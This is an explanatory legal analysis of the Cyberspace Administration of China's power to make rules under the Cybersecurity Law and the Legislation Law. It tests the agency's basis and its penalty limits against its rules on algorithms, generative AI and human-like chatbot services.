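# The Cyberspace Administration of China's power to make rules under the Cybersecurity Law and the Legislation Law

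## What the CAC is and what Article 8 of the Cybersecurity Law gives it

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's national internet regulator and, under a second name, the office of a Chinese Communist Party commission. It oversees online content, data security and personal information, and it writes most of the binding rules on offering AI services to the Chinese public. These rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and, since July 2026, companion chatbots.

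China had no statute devoted to AI when 贾 and 龙 (2026) reviewed a draft of the rules on AI companions. Their paper, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, observes that the regulator had to borrow its authority from other basic laws. The broadest provision it borrows from is the coordination clause of the Cybersecurity Law, which was in Article 8 of the 2016 text and has been in Article 9 since 1 January 2026. The clause makes the national cyberspace authority responsible for the overall coordination of cybersecurity work and related supervision. It does not mention making rules, but the agency, whose rules bind thousands of companies, rests much of its authority on it.

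In China, laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest after the constitution. Administrative regulations, which are issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, come next. Departmental rules rank below both. They are binding legislation from a central government department or another body that a law designates, and they may not contradict anything above them. Normative documents, such as official notices and opinions, rank below departmental rules and are not legislation. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey from the law firm Han Kun, China's AI rules consist of departmental rules and normative documents under three laws: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 91 of the Legislation Law requires a departmental rule to have a basis in higher law.

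### How the agency acquired its powers

Before 2011 the State Council Information Office shared control of the internet industry with at least 14 ministries and offices. According to Mondaq's *China's New State Internet Information Office*, this arrangement led to poor coordination and conflict. To address this, the government announced a State Internet Information Office on 4 May 2011. China Daily (2011) reported that the new office would direct and coordinate online content management, approve businesses connected with online news, and investigate and punish websites that broke the law.

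The internet office was hardly a separate agency. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the fullest English-language account of the CAC's legal position, traces it to the Party's propaganda system. The office sat inside the State Council Information Office, which was the government name of the Party's External Propaganda Office, and one official headed all three. In early 2014 the Party set up a leading group for cybersecurity and "informatization" (the spread of information technology through the economy and government), chaired by Xi Jinping, and merged the internet office with the group's general office.

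The State Council then gave the office its first broad mandate in a one-sentence notice on 26 August 2014. It authorised the "re-established" office to manage online content nationwide and to carry out supervision and law enforcement. DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China to Be Responsible* (2014) has the text in Chinese and English. The immediate background was false reports and libel on social media, according to Xinhua's *New office to regulate Internet content in China* (2014). The office kept its Chinese name but took a new official English name, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

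The State Council's *Notice on Authorizing the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014) grants broad powers, but only over online content. It does not mention network security or data protection. Its legal rank is not obvious. The database China Laws Portal classes it as an administrative regulation still in force, but the State Council issued it as a notice to ministries and provincial governments, without the numbered articles of an ordinary regulation.

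The Cybersecurity Law extended the CAC's role beyond regulating online content. The Standing Committee adopted it on 7 November 2016, and it came into force on 1 June 2017. It also gave the CAC's role a higher legal rank, because that role was now set out in a law.

Less than a year later, in March 2018, the Party published a restructuring plan that changed the agency's place in the state. According to the summary attached to CSIS's *Publication of the Full Text of the Plan for Deepening the Reform* (2018), the plan shifted significant authority from the State Council to the Party. The leading group became the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the CAC is the state name of that commission's office. A State Council notice of 22 March 2018 described the office and the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates" and listed them among the bodies directly under the Party's Central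 Committee. DigiChina sees a further sign of this in the notice's formatting, which gives a bullet to each component of the State Council system but not to the CAC.

The leadership is shared too. Zhuang Rongwen became head of the commission's office in August 2018 and was also a deputy head of the Party's Publicity Department, according to Beijing Review's *New Cyberspace Affairs Head* (2018). Zhuang signed the AI rules of 2021, 2022 and 2023 under the state title, director of the CAC. The double identity raises questions of accountability. It also creates a more technical difficulty, because departmental rules have traditionally come from agencies of the State Council, and the State Council had placed the CAC outside its own system.

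Two laws passed in 2021 then extended the CAC's responsibilities. The Data Security Law made it responsible for the overall coordination of online data security, and the Personal Information Protection Law made it responsible for planning, coordinating and supervising the protection of personal information. Both laws also confirmed its authority over data leaving the country.

### The coordination clause, phrase by phrase

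The clause refers to 国家网信部门 rather than naming the CAC. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the amended text, renders the term as "the national cyberspace affairs departments". DigiChina notes that readers generally take it to mean the CAC and, where appropriate, its local branches. Because the clause names a function instead of an organisation, the legislature did not have to amend the law when the Party absorbed the agency more fully in 2018.

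Under Article 8, this authority coordinates "cybersecurity work". Article 76 defines cybersecurity in technical terms, as the capability to keep networks stable and reliable by preventing attacks, intrusions and accidents, and to protect the integrity, secrecy and availability of data. The law as a whole is broader, with a chapter on online information and a provision on illegal content in Article 52. Still, someone reading only the definition would not expect Article 8 to cover a chatbot's personality.

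The next words, "related supervision and administration", are ambiguous. They could mean that the CAC supervises companies itself, in addition to coordinating cybersecurity work, or that it coordinates other agencies' supervision. Chinese word order favours the second, narrower meaning, because a single verb phrase, 统筹协调 ("plan and coordinate as a whole"), governs both objects. DigiChina's paraphrase also takes this meaning, describing the CAC as coordinating supervision among agencies whose jurisdictions overlap.

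The rest of the clause leaves cybersecurity protection and supervision to the State Council's telecommunications authority (the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology), the police and "other relevant agencies", each within its own duties and in accordance with the Cybersecurity Law and other laws and administrative regulations. For local government, it refers to other national provisions. The chapter on liability is consistent with this division, assigning most fines to the "relevant main oversight departments" and some to the police, without naming the CAC. The coordination clause alone is therefore a weak basis for direct supervision by the CAC, though other articles plainly provide for it.

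The amending decision of 28 October 2025, which Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reproduces in full, renumbered the old Article 8 without revising it. The article moved down one place because the Standing Committee inserted a new Article 3, on the leadership of the Communist Party. The translation of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2016) has "overall planning and coordination" where CSET has "overall coordination", but that difference comes from the translators.

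The same amendment brought AI into the law for the first time. The new Article 20 commits "the state" to supporting research on algorithms, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The legislature could have settled the matter here, but the article names no agency to do any of this, and the amendment left the wording of the CAC's coordination clause unchanged.

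### Where the law gives the CAC a definite job

Other articles of the Cybersecurity Law are much more specific. The table lists those that assign the national cyberspace authority a particular task, using the numbers in force since January 2026. Each number is two higher than in the 2016 text, so Article 37 on data exports, as cited in older writing, is now Article 39. "Critical infrastructure" here means information systems in fields such as energy, finance and transport whose failure could seriously endanger national security or the public interest.

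| Article | Task | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Publish catalogues of key network equipment and specialised security products, which need certification or testing before sale | State Council departments |
| 37 | Organise national security reviews when operators of critical infrastructure buy products or services that may affect national security | State Council departments |
| 39 | Write the measures for security assessments before such operators send personal information or important data abroad | State Council departments |
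| 41 | Coordinate spot checks, emergency drills, information sharing and technical help for critical infrastructure | Relevant departments |
| 52 | Require network operators to stop and delete illegal information, and have such material from abroad blocked | Relevant departments |
| 53 | Strengthen the collection and analysis of security information, and issue warnings | Relevant departments |
| 55 | Set up risk assessment and emergency response, with plans and drills | Relevant departments |

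Unlike the coordination clause, each of these articles identifies an activity, and most identify the companies or products concerned. Only Article 39 expressly calls on the CAC to write measures, which gives its power to regulate data exports by critical infrastructure a basis in the text. The law has no similar provision for AI services. Where the law pairs the CAC with "relevant departments of the State Council", it does not call them "other" departments. DigiChina takes this as a sign that the legislature did not regard the CAC as a State Council department.

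DigiChina concluded in 2022 that the CAC's direct rule-making powers remained unclear outside two areas, online content and cross-border data transfer. Those are the areas where it has a specific grant of power, in the 2014 notice and in the provisions on data exports. The CAC's practice suggests that it has noticed the difference. In October 2021 it published draft measures on data exports in its own name, citing the three laws. A month later, when it published draft regulations to implement those laws as a whole, it cited the State Council's legislative plan for that year, which had assigned it to lead the drafting.

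### How the CAC states its own basis

The CAC normally opens a rule with an article listing the legislation it relies on. The clearest example is the 2017 rules on internet news, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017). Article 1 cites the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council's older measures on internet information services, and the 2014 notice. Article 4 makes the CAC responsible for supervision, administration and law enforcement over internet news services nationwide, and does not mention coordination. It applies the language of the 2014 notice to one kind of content, and the rule falls well within the power that notice grants.

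By the end of 2019 the CAC was using different wording. It issued *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), a set of rules on the "ecology" of online content, without any co-signing ministry. Article 1 names the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the measures on internet information services. It doesn't name the 2014 notice, but the list is open-ended and the CAC may still have had the notice in mind. Article 3 keeps the structure of the coordination clause but changes what is coordinated. The national cyberspace authority now coordinates the governance of online content and related supervision, and other departments act within their own duties.

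The AI rules adopted that formula. The CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), on synthetic text, images, sound and video, puts the CAC in charge of coordinating the governance of "deep synthesis" services and has the telecommunications and police authorities supervise them within their own fields. Two ministries co-signed it. The CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), on generative AI, was co-signed by six other departments and cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress alongside the three laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

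The CAC's draft of the companion rules, published for comment in *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), listed eight laws and regulations as its basis, beginning with the Civil Code, and used the coordination formula for "human-like interaction services". The final version of 10 April 2026, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates into Japanese, names only four: the three laws and the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online. It keeps the coordination formula but replaces the vague reference to State Council departments with a list covering economic planning, industry, police, market regulation and the press. The first four of these bodies issued the rules jointly with the CAC.

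The legal difficulty is that the legislature gave the CAC the job of coordinating cybersecurity work, but the CAC describes itself in its rules as coordinating whatever field each rule concerns. Some of those fields are far removed from network security. The companion rules, for example, require a provider to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and forbid it to make emotional dependence a goal of the service. The data laws can support the articles on chat logs and training data, and the regulations on minors can support those on children. It is harder to say which of the four named sources supports a duty to protect adults from growing too attached to a chatbot. Joint signature helps somewhat because each ministry brings its own powers, but the CAC and its partners cannot create a power they lack by describing it in a departmental rule.

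## Why a departmental rule needs a higher law behind it

Article 91 of the Legislation Law, which governs who may legislate in China and how, stops a department from giving itself new powers without a basis in higher law. In the official English translation, the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), the first paragraph of the article lists the bodies that may issue departmental rules and confines each to its own authority. The second requires a departmental rule to implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without a basis in one of these, a rule may not reduce the rights of citizens or organisations, add to their obligations, increase the issuing department's powers or reduce its statutory duties.

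A rule therefore has to come from an eligible body, stay within that body's field, and have grounds in higher legislation for any burden it imposes. These are separate tests, so a transport ministry with the power to make rules on road haulage still can't impose a new duty on hauliers merely because it thinks the duty is sensible.

### Whether the CAC may issue rules at all

Until 2023, every body that the law listed as able to make departmental rules belonged to the State Council. Article 80 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) gave this power to ministries and commissions, the central bank, the national audit office, and agencies with administrative functions directly under the State Council. The CAC is hard to fit into any of these groups because the State Council had placed it outside its own system in 2018. Yet according to DigiChina,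 the CAC's website shows that it has issued departmental rules since 2017.

Reorganisation had clearer consequences for the patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration. In a drafting note on its new rule-making procedure, the office explains that the market regulator repealed the old procedure in 2019, after a reorganisation. The office regained its power to make rules only after the next reorganisation.

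The amendment that took effect on 15 March 2023 added "bodies prescribed by law" (法律规定的机构) to the list. The legislature said very little about why. Wang Chen (2023), a vice-chairman of the Standing Committee, presented the draft to the National People's Congress in *关于《中华人民共和国立法法（修正草案）》的说明*. He attributed the change, in one sentence, to the provisions of relevant laws and to practical need, without naming the laws or any body.

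The reference to existing laws suggests that the legislature was partly catching up with powers it had already granted. NPC Observer, a website that follows the national legislature, cites an example in *NPC 2023* (2023). The Cryptography Law gave rule-making authority to the State Cryptography Administration, a Party body with only a nominal state identity. NPC Observer regards the amendment as more than technical because it expressly allows the Standing Committee to create further rule-making bodies and implicitly subjects them to the Legislation Law's limits.

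Whether the new words cover the CAC depends on what a law has to prescribe. If a law only has to give a body administrative functions, the CAC qualifies under the Cybersecurity Law and both data laws. If the law must also give the body power to make rules, the CAC's position is weaker, because the Cybersecurity Law requires it to write measures on data exports but contains no general grant of rule-making power. The first reading fits the wording better, because the phrase describes the body and Article 91 deals separately with the extent of its authority. However, that reading could cover almost any organisation to which a law gives an administrative task.

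### Horsley's doubt about the legal category

Jamie Horsley, the China law scholar who wrote DigiChina's 2022 study, raised a more basic doubt that the CAC's provisions might not be departmental rules at all. Chinese legislation usually refers to "laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules" when it lists the sources of a permission or duty. The Personal Information Protection Law instead refers to laws, administrative regulations and the provisions of the national cyberspace authority. Horsley took this as a hint that the legislature saw those provisions as different from departmental rules.

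Horsley suggested that the provisions might eventually become a new category of legislation, as the regulations of the State Supervision Commission had. That commission is an anti-corruption body that works jointly with the Party's disciplinary commission. The provisions might instead be normative documents or internal Party regulations. The difference would matter to a company, because an administrative agency's normative documents are not legally enforceable and Party regulations traditionally did not apply to non-members.

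The 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law gave the supervision commission's regulations a separate category, in Article 118, but did not create one for the CAC. It added "bodies prescribed by law", without naming them, to the article on departmental rules. If the CAC is one of those bodies, its rules now have an ordinary legal category.

Another, simpler explanation for the wording that troubled Horsley may be that the drafters only wanted to specify whose rules counted. The State Council's procedural regulations on rule-making, *规章制定程序条例* (2017), give 规定 ("provisions") and 办法 ("measures") as the usual titles for rules. The Personal Information Protection Law uses 规定, and the CAC's AI rules have one or the other in their titles.

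Still, the amendment does not name the CAC, and it left the Personal Information Protection Law unchanged. If earlier laws did not authorize the CAC's rules on algorithms and synthetic media, the amendment may not do so either, because the CAC issued those rules before March 2023 and Article 104 of the Legislation Law generally rules out retroactive effect.

The definition of a departmental rule in the State Council's *Regulations on the Record-filing Review of Regulations and Rules* (2024) supports including the CAC among the bodies that can issue one. The last group of issuers it lists is 法律规定的机构 ("agencies as prescribed by the law"), the phrase used in the Legislation Law. The LexisNexis translation adds "of the State Council" after "agencies", which would exclude a body outside the State Council.

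The Chinese text of the regulations then labels all the issuers collectively as "State Council departments" (国务院部门). This is a drafting abbreviation, and it would be odd to read it as moving a Party body back into the government. The label still has a practical effect, because later articles require "State Council departments" to file their rules. Xinhua reported in September 2024 that the regulations brought rules by bodies prescribed by law into the filing system and settled who had to submit them. The Legislation Law has a similar inconsistency. Article 2 in the Chinese text still refers to "State Council departmental rules", though Article 91 no longer confines the issuers to the State Council's own agencies.

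### What another merged body did

The State Cryptography Administration shows that a merged Party-state body can openly accept the ordinary limits. In December 2021, more than a year before the amendment, it published its own rule-making procedure, *国家密码管理局规章制定程序规定* (2021). The document cites the Legislation Law and the Cryptography Law as its basis and repeats the ban on adding duties or powers without higher authority. It provides for an annual rule-making plan, a public comment period of generally at least 30 days, and filing with the State Council within 30 days of publication.

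The same procedure explicitly requires the administration to obtain the consent of the Party's central leading group on cryptography before making rules on major matters, and the group's approval before publishing important rules. The administration therefore answers to the Party on policy, but accepts that state law sets the form and limits of its rules.

When Horsley wrote in August 2022, the CAC had published neither a comparable procedure nor annual rule-making plans. It often gave the public 30 days to comment on drafts, but sometimes less. The lack of a published procedure and plans does not make its rules invalid, because the State Council's general procedure governs departmental rules whether or not an agency publishes its own version. But it left outsiders with less evidence of how the CAC understood its position. The cryptography regulator also had a clearer starting point, because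 a law gave it rule-making authority.

### Matters that belong to several departments

As an eligible issuer, the CAC can make rules only within its own authority. For AI services, that authority depends heavily on the coordination clause of the Cybersecurity Law (Article 8 in the 2016 text, now Article 9). A coordinator's field almost inevitably overlaps with those of other agencies, and the Legislation Law has a separate provision for such overlaps.

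Under Article 92, when a matter falls within the authority of two or more State Council departments, they must either ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or issue a rule jointly. Under the procedural regulations, if conditions are not yet ripe for an administrative regulation and a rule is necessary, the departments must make it together, and a rule made by only one of them is void.

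The CAC often issues rules jointly with other departments. Han Kun's list of new legislation for May 2026 includes rules on distributing online content through multiple channels, which the CAC issued with the police, culture, market and broadcasting authorities. They took effect on 1 September 2026. The CAC issued the 2019 rules on the "ecology" of online content alone, but its 2014 mandate over online content makes acting alone easier to defend there. A rule on an aspect of AI other than content, such as product safety, would be harder for it to issue alone.

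Article 92 applies to "departments of the State Council", so read literally, it might not cover a matter shared between the CAC and a single ministry. It would cover such a matter on NPC Observer's view that the 2023 amendment subjects the new bodies to the law's procedural and substantive requirements. The collective label in the 2024 regulations supports this view. It would also be strange if a Party-affiliated body had more freedom to legislate alone than an ordinary ministry.

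Issuing a rule jointly solves a problem of jurisdiction, but every department that signs it remains subject to Article 91. A State Council administrative regulation is stronger because it can itself provide the legal basis for a new duty. That route may now be quicker. Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) reports that revised procedures, in force since 1 July 2026, call for faster work on urgently needed regulations of limited scope.

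### Is coordination a ground for new duties?

The CAC's measures on data exports have a sound legal basis because Article 39 of the amended Cybersecurity Law already requires a security assessment. The measures only have to set out the procedure. The coordination clause, by contrast, imposes no duty on companies.

On a broad reading, the supervision clause is enough, because Article 91 requires a "basis", which need not spell out each duty in advance, and supervision would achieve little without the power to set standards. The procedural regulations give this reading some support. Under Article 8, departmental rules should not repeat what higher legislation already states clearly, so they must be able to add something. Article 16 requires consultation when a draft adds obligations with a major effect on the public, which implies that some rules may lawfully add them.

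On the narrow reading, the clause divides work among agencies. It may show that a subject belongs to the CAC, but another provision must establish the duty itself, at least in general terms. For instance, the CAC could specify how a company should perform a duty to protect personal information, but could not create an unrelated duty just because the company uses a network.

The structure of Article 91 favours the narrow reading. The first paragraph already requires a department to stay within its authority. If authority over a field were enough to justify any new duty in that field, the ban in the second paragraph would prohibit almost nothing. The best arguments for the broad reading show that rules may add detail, and even obligations, when higher legislation supports them, but not that a grant of jurisdiction provides that support by itself.

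The text is open to argument on how specific the supporting provision must be. A general duty to keep a service secure can plausibly support a requirement to test it for vulnerabilities, but it is a weaker basis for rules on how a chatbot should respond to a lonely user. A requirement looks less like implementation the further it moves from the purpose of the higher provision.

Article 91 also accepts State Council decisions and orders as grounds for a departmental rule, which helps the CAC with online content. The 2014 notice would be enough if it counts as a State Council decision, even if it is not an administrative regulation. But the notice, too, mainly gives authority to an agency, so it supports the CAC's power to supervise content much better than it supports every duty the CAC might wish to impose on a content provider.

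The ban on departments enlarging their own powers raises the same problem, as the case of the ride-hailing company DiDi shows. On 2 July 2021, two days after DiDi's New York share offering, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company. The rules then in force tied such reviews to purchases of products and services. On 10 July the CAC published a draft revision extending them to foreign listings by certain companies holding personal information on more than a million people. Horsley described this as an attempt to establish legal authority for something the CAC had already begun to do. Under Article 91, the revision needed support from higher legislation because an agency cannot expand its jurisdiction through its own rule alone.

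### What Article 20 adds for AI

Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, the new article on AI, names no supervising agency and places no duty on companies. The CAC can use it mainly to show that AI falls within the law's subject matter. On a broad reading, a rule requiring companies to assess their AI systems implements the law, because Article 20 calls for stronger supervision of AI and the coordination clause gives the CAC the role of coordinating cybersecurity supervision.

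On a narrow reading, Article 20 states a policy for "the state" as a whole. The industry ministry or the police could cite it as readily as the CAC, and any of them would still need a more specific provision before imposing a duty. This seems the better reading. Article 20 strengthens the claim that AI supervision is part of cybersecurity work, but its commitment to stronger supervision does not specify what a company must do or which agency may require it. Still, a reviewing body that wanted to uphold an AI rule could adopt the broad reading without distorting the text.

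### How the State Council can correct a faulty rule

Article 99 of the Legislation Law sets the ranking of laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules. Under Article 102, departmental rules have equal force, so the CAC's coordinating role does not make its rules superior to a ministry's. If two rules conflict, the State Council decides which applies.

The grounds for changing or annulling a rule under Article 107 include exceeding the issuer's authority, contradicting an upper-level law, being inappropriate and violating the required procedure. A rule that imposes a duty without any basis could be changed or annulled on at least the first two grounds, because it contradicts Article 91. Article 108 lets the State Council change or annul an inappropriate departmental rule, but the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress cannot annul one directly.

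Article 109 requires the issuer to file a departmental rule with the State Council within 30 days of promulgation. Under the 2024 regulations, the lead department files a joint rule. The Ministry of Justice reviews filings on the State Council's behalf. It refuses to register documents that fall outside the definition of a rule, and it publishes a monthly catalogue of those it has registered. The catalogue could help answer Horsley's question, because an entry for a CAC rule would show that the ministry accepts it as a departmental rule.

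Since 1 November 2024, when the new regulations replaced those from 2001, the ministry has had to review filed rules on its own initiative, generally within two months. It examines whether a rule exceeds the issuer's authority, contradicts higher legislation or breaches procedure, and whether its measures suit its purpose and actual conditions. It must also check that the rule conforms with major decisions of the Party leadership and the State Council, but a rule that conforms could still fail on legal grounds.

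If the ministry finds a fault in a rule, it can raise the matter with the issuer or send a written opinion recommending amendment or repeal. It can also refer the case to the State Council for a decision. The issuer then has 30 days from notification to report what it has done. Companies and citizens may propose a review if they believe a rule contradicts a law or administrative regulation, though the regulations do not guarantee them a public ruling.

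NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the ministry found 75 problematic pieces of legislation in 2023, including 23 administrative rules that the issuers later corrected. The 23 rules include both departmental and local government rules, and NPC Observer identifies none as a CAC rule. The State Council is not known to have changed or annulled a CAC rule through this process. But the ministry can settle a problem by talking to the issuer, and the regulations do not require it to publish its annual review report, so a rule could be corrected without outsiders learning of it.

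## What CAC rules may punish and require, tested on the AI rules

Article 91 of the Legislation Law limits the duties a departmental rule may impose. The power to punish a breach of those duties comes from the Administrative Penalty Law, which covers warnings, fines, closures and other official punishments outside the criminal law. This statute gives departments much less power to set penalties than it gives the State Council.

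### The limits on penalties

Article 13 of the Administrative Penalty Law distinguishes acts that higher legislation already punishes from matters on which "no laws or administrative regulations have been enacted". On those matters, a department's rules may create penalties "such as" a warning, public criticism or a limited fine, according to the official English version, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021). The words "such as" suggest that a department could add other penalties.

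In the Chinese wording, the list of penalties is closed. The bilingual text of the National People's Congress' *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)* (2021) gives the list as 警告、通报批评或者一定数额罚款 (a warning, public criticism or a fine of a certain amount), with no equivalent of "such as". Article 9 confirms this, because its catch-all category of "other" penalties covers only those in laws and administrative regulations.

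The State Council sets the maximum fine. Its notice of 15 November 2021, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施〈中华人民共和国行政处罚法〉的通知*, allows departments to create fines by rule only where there is an urgent administrative need. In February 2024 it added further limits in an opinion on fines, *国务院关于进一步规范和监督罚款设定与实施的指导意见*. Together, the law and these two documents give a department the following questions to work through:

1. Is the document a departmental rule? Under Article 16, a normative document may not create any penalty, and the 2021 notice makes such a penalty void.
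2. Does a law or administrative regulation already punish the act? If so, the rule may only add detail, within the acts, types of penalty and range in the higher legislation. If that legislation punishes the act without a fine, the rule may not add one.
3. If there is no such law or regulation, how serious is the act? A rule may create a warning, public criticism or a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The limit is 200,000 yuan if the act affects people's life and health or financial security and has harmful consequences. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval.
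4. Does higher legislation fine similar acts? If so, the rule's fine may not be larger.

Article 13 refers to the rules of State Council departments, and the State Council addressed its 2021 notice to its own ministries and agencies and to provincial governments. Read literally, neither covers the CAC, which the State Council has placed outside its system. This reading would restrict the CAC further, because it could not create any penalty by rule unless a ministry with that power also signed the rule.

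The words "no laws or administrative regulations have been enacted" cause a further difficulty, because the CAC opens its AI rules by naming the laws they implement and so can hardly argue that no law exists in the field. On a strict reading, if a law imposes a duty but sets no penalty for breaching it, a rule could not set one either. Articles 11 and 12 support this reading because they expressly let the State Council and local legislatures "supplement" penalties missing from a law, a power that Article 13 does not give departments.

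The AI rules instead apply the test to each act, and create penalties where laws and administrative regulations "have no provision". The State Council's notice fits this looser reading fairly well because it compares a new fine with the fines for similar acts in higher legislation. That comparison is most useful where legislation already covers part of a field.

### A worked example

Article 69 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, directly punishes a chatbot provider that ignores a CAC order to delete illegal content. The table compares the largest fine that provider could face with the largest fine for a provider that breaks a duty found only in a departmental rule.

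| Seriousness of the breach | Fine under Article 69 | Fine that a rule can create alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| The company refuses to correct it, or the circumstances are serious | 2 million yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Exceptionally severe effects | 10 million yuan | 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if it harms life and health or financial security |

The maximum fine under the law is 50 or 100 times larger. Article 69 also allows fines of up to 1 million yuan on the people responsible. In serious cases, the authorities can suspend the business, close its website or app, or revoke its licences.

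Comparison with similar acts can lower the limit further. Article 61 fines a company 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for a first failure to perform certain security duties, and up to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the failure or causes harm. A rule that fined a similar first failure could therefore set a maximum of 50,000 yuan, while a rule that fined only companies that refused to correct the failure could go up to the general limit of 100,000 yuan.

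A company that breaches a CAC rule containing no fines can therefore still face heavy sanctions if its conduct also breaches the Cybersecurity Law. A reference to that law in the rule does not increase the penalty, because the law would apply anyway.

The CAC can't use a rule to bring more conduct within these penalties. Article 49, which Article 69 enforces, covers information that "laws or administrative regulations" prohibit, and the list of security duties in Article 23 ends with other obligations under the same two kinds of legislation. A departmental rule is neither a law nor an administrative regulation. The CAC can't rely on the coordination clause (Article 8 in the 2016 text, now Article 9) either, because the law's chapter on liability attaches no penalty to it.

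### The algorithm and generative AI rules

The CAC adopted its rules on recommendation algorithms, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*, on 16 November 2021, the day after the State Council issued its notice. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) reports that the draft had put the CAC alone in charge. The CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator all issued the final text. It names the three laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and the State Council's measures on internet information services.

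Article 31 of the algorithm rules covers breaches of ten provisions, including those on filing an algorithm and letting users turn off recommendations. Higher legislation applies first. If it doesn't cover the breach, the authorities may issue a warning or public criticism and order a correction. If the company refuses to make the correction or the case is serious, they order it to suspend information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

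The top of that range equals the State Council's limit, and the range satisfies the 2024 opinion's guideline that a maximum fine should generally be no more than ten times the minimum. Article 32 creates no penalties for other duties, such as those on minors, delivery workers' pay and price discrimination, and refers to existing legislation instead. So the fines are within the CAC's power, but the suspension of updates is not on Article 13's closed list.

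The April 2023 draft on generative AI, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), had a similar scheme. It named the three laws and applied their penalties first. Where those laws set no penalty, it provided for warnings, criticism and orders to correct, then suspension or termination of the service with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

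The CAC's final measures of July 2023, which six other departments signed, dropped both the fine and termination. They added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to the legal basis and to the list of laws under which the authorities can punish providers. Where higher legislation sets no penalty, the authorities can still warn, criticise, order a correction and eventually suspend the service.

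This change is more lenient for duties that appear only in the measures, but a provider that also breaches the Cybersecurity Law still faces that law's fines. Oddly, the measures no longer contain the fine, which Article 13 clearly permits, but still contain suspension, which it does not mention.

### The 2026 measures on human-like services

The CAC restored fines in Order No. 21, its measures on human-like AI services, which it issued with four other bodies. The measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft had no fine. Under Article 30 of the final text, in City-Yuwa's translation, a provider that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, may have to pay 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the breach endangers life and health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

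These figures match both of the State Council's limits, and the condition for the higher fine closely follows the wording of the 2021 notice. The CAC appears to treat the limits as binding, although the notice was not addressed to it. This is also some evidence that the CAC regards its AI rules as ordinary departmental rules.

The CAC added fines while cutting the list of higher legislation from eight items to four. It dropped the Civil Code and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, among others.

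The omission of the Civil Code matters most because the Code protects life, health and dignity as private rights, and so comes closest to addressing the harms that a companion chatbot might cause an adult. The list in the final text is open-ended, so the CAC could still invoke the Code. But even naming the Code would not have settled the question of the CAC's authority, because a private right against harm does not by itself authorise a regulator to tell companies how to prevent that harm.

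### Whether a rule may suspend a service

All three AI rules let the authorities stop some or all of a service even where higher legislation has no penalty. The 2026 measures go furthest. When the authorities first order a correction, they may also require the provider to suspend new registrations or other services. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they order it to stop providing the service. The draft had provided only for a suspension in those cases.

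There is a good case that these orders are penalties. Article 9 of the Administrative Penalty Law lists restrictions on business activity, orders to suspend business and orders to close as penalties. The Cybersecurity Law treats suspending a business and closing an app as sanctions for serious breaches, alongside revoking a licence. In the AI rules, the orders appear in provisions on legal liability and, in two of the three, next to a fine. The State Council's notice also forbids departments from disguising a penalty as another administrative measure.

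The CAC could reply that a suspension prevents further harm while the provider fixes the fault. Article 2 of the Administrative Penalty Law defines a penalty as a punishment, and Article 28 requires an authority to order a correction when it imposes a penalty, which suggests that a corrective order is not itself a penalty. If a chatbot is encouraging users to harm themselves, taking it offline until it is safe is hard to describe as mere punishment.

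Whether a suspension order is a penalty or a corrective measure should depend on its purpose. An order that ends once the provider corrects the fault can count as a corrective measure. But the rules also allow suspension simply because a case is serious, and the 2026 measures set no end date for an order to stop. An order of that kind punishes past conduct, so it needs a basis in a law or administrative regulation. Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law provides that basis if the provider has also breached Article 49 or 52 of that law. The power to suspend is doubtful if the duty breached is found only in a departmental rule. Under the 2021 notice, the authorities are to obtain an official interpretation when there is a dispute over whether a measure is a penalty.

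### What the CAC cited in its labelling case

In September 2026 the CAC published ten enforcement cases (*国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例*), two of which involved AI services. A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that generated text and images without the required labels, and the company had not carried out a security assessment. The authorities ordered the mini-program offline.

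To support its order against the mini-program, the CAC cited the rules on synthetic media, the 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content, and provisions on security assessments. It did not name the Cybersecurity Law, though it ended the list with "and other legal provisions". In all eight cases that did not involve AI, it named that law or one of the two data laws. If the order was a penalty, none of the documents the CAC named could have created that penalty. The order is easier to defend as a correction if the mini-program could return once the company added labels and completed the assessment.

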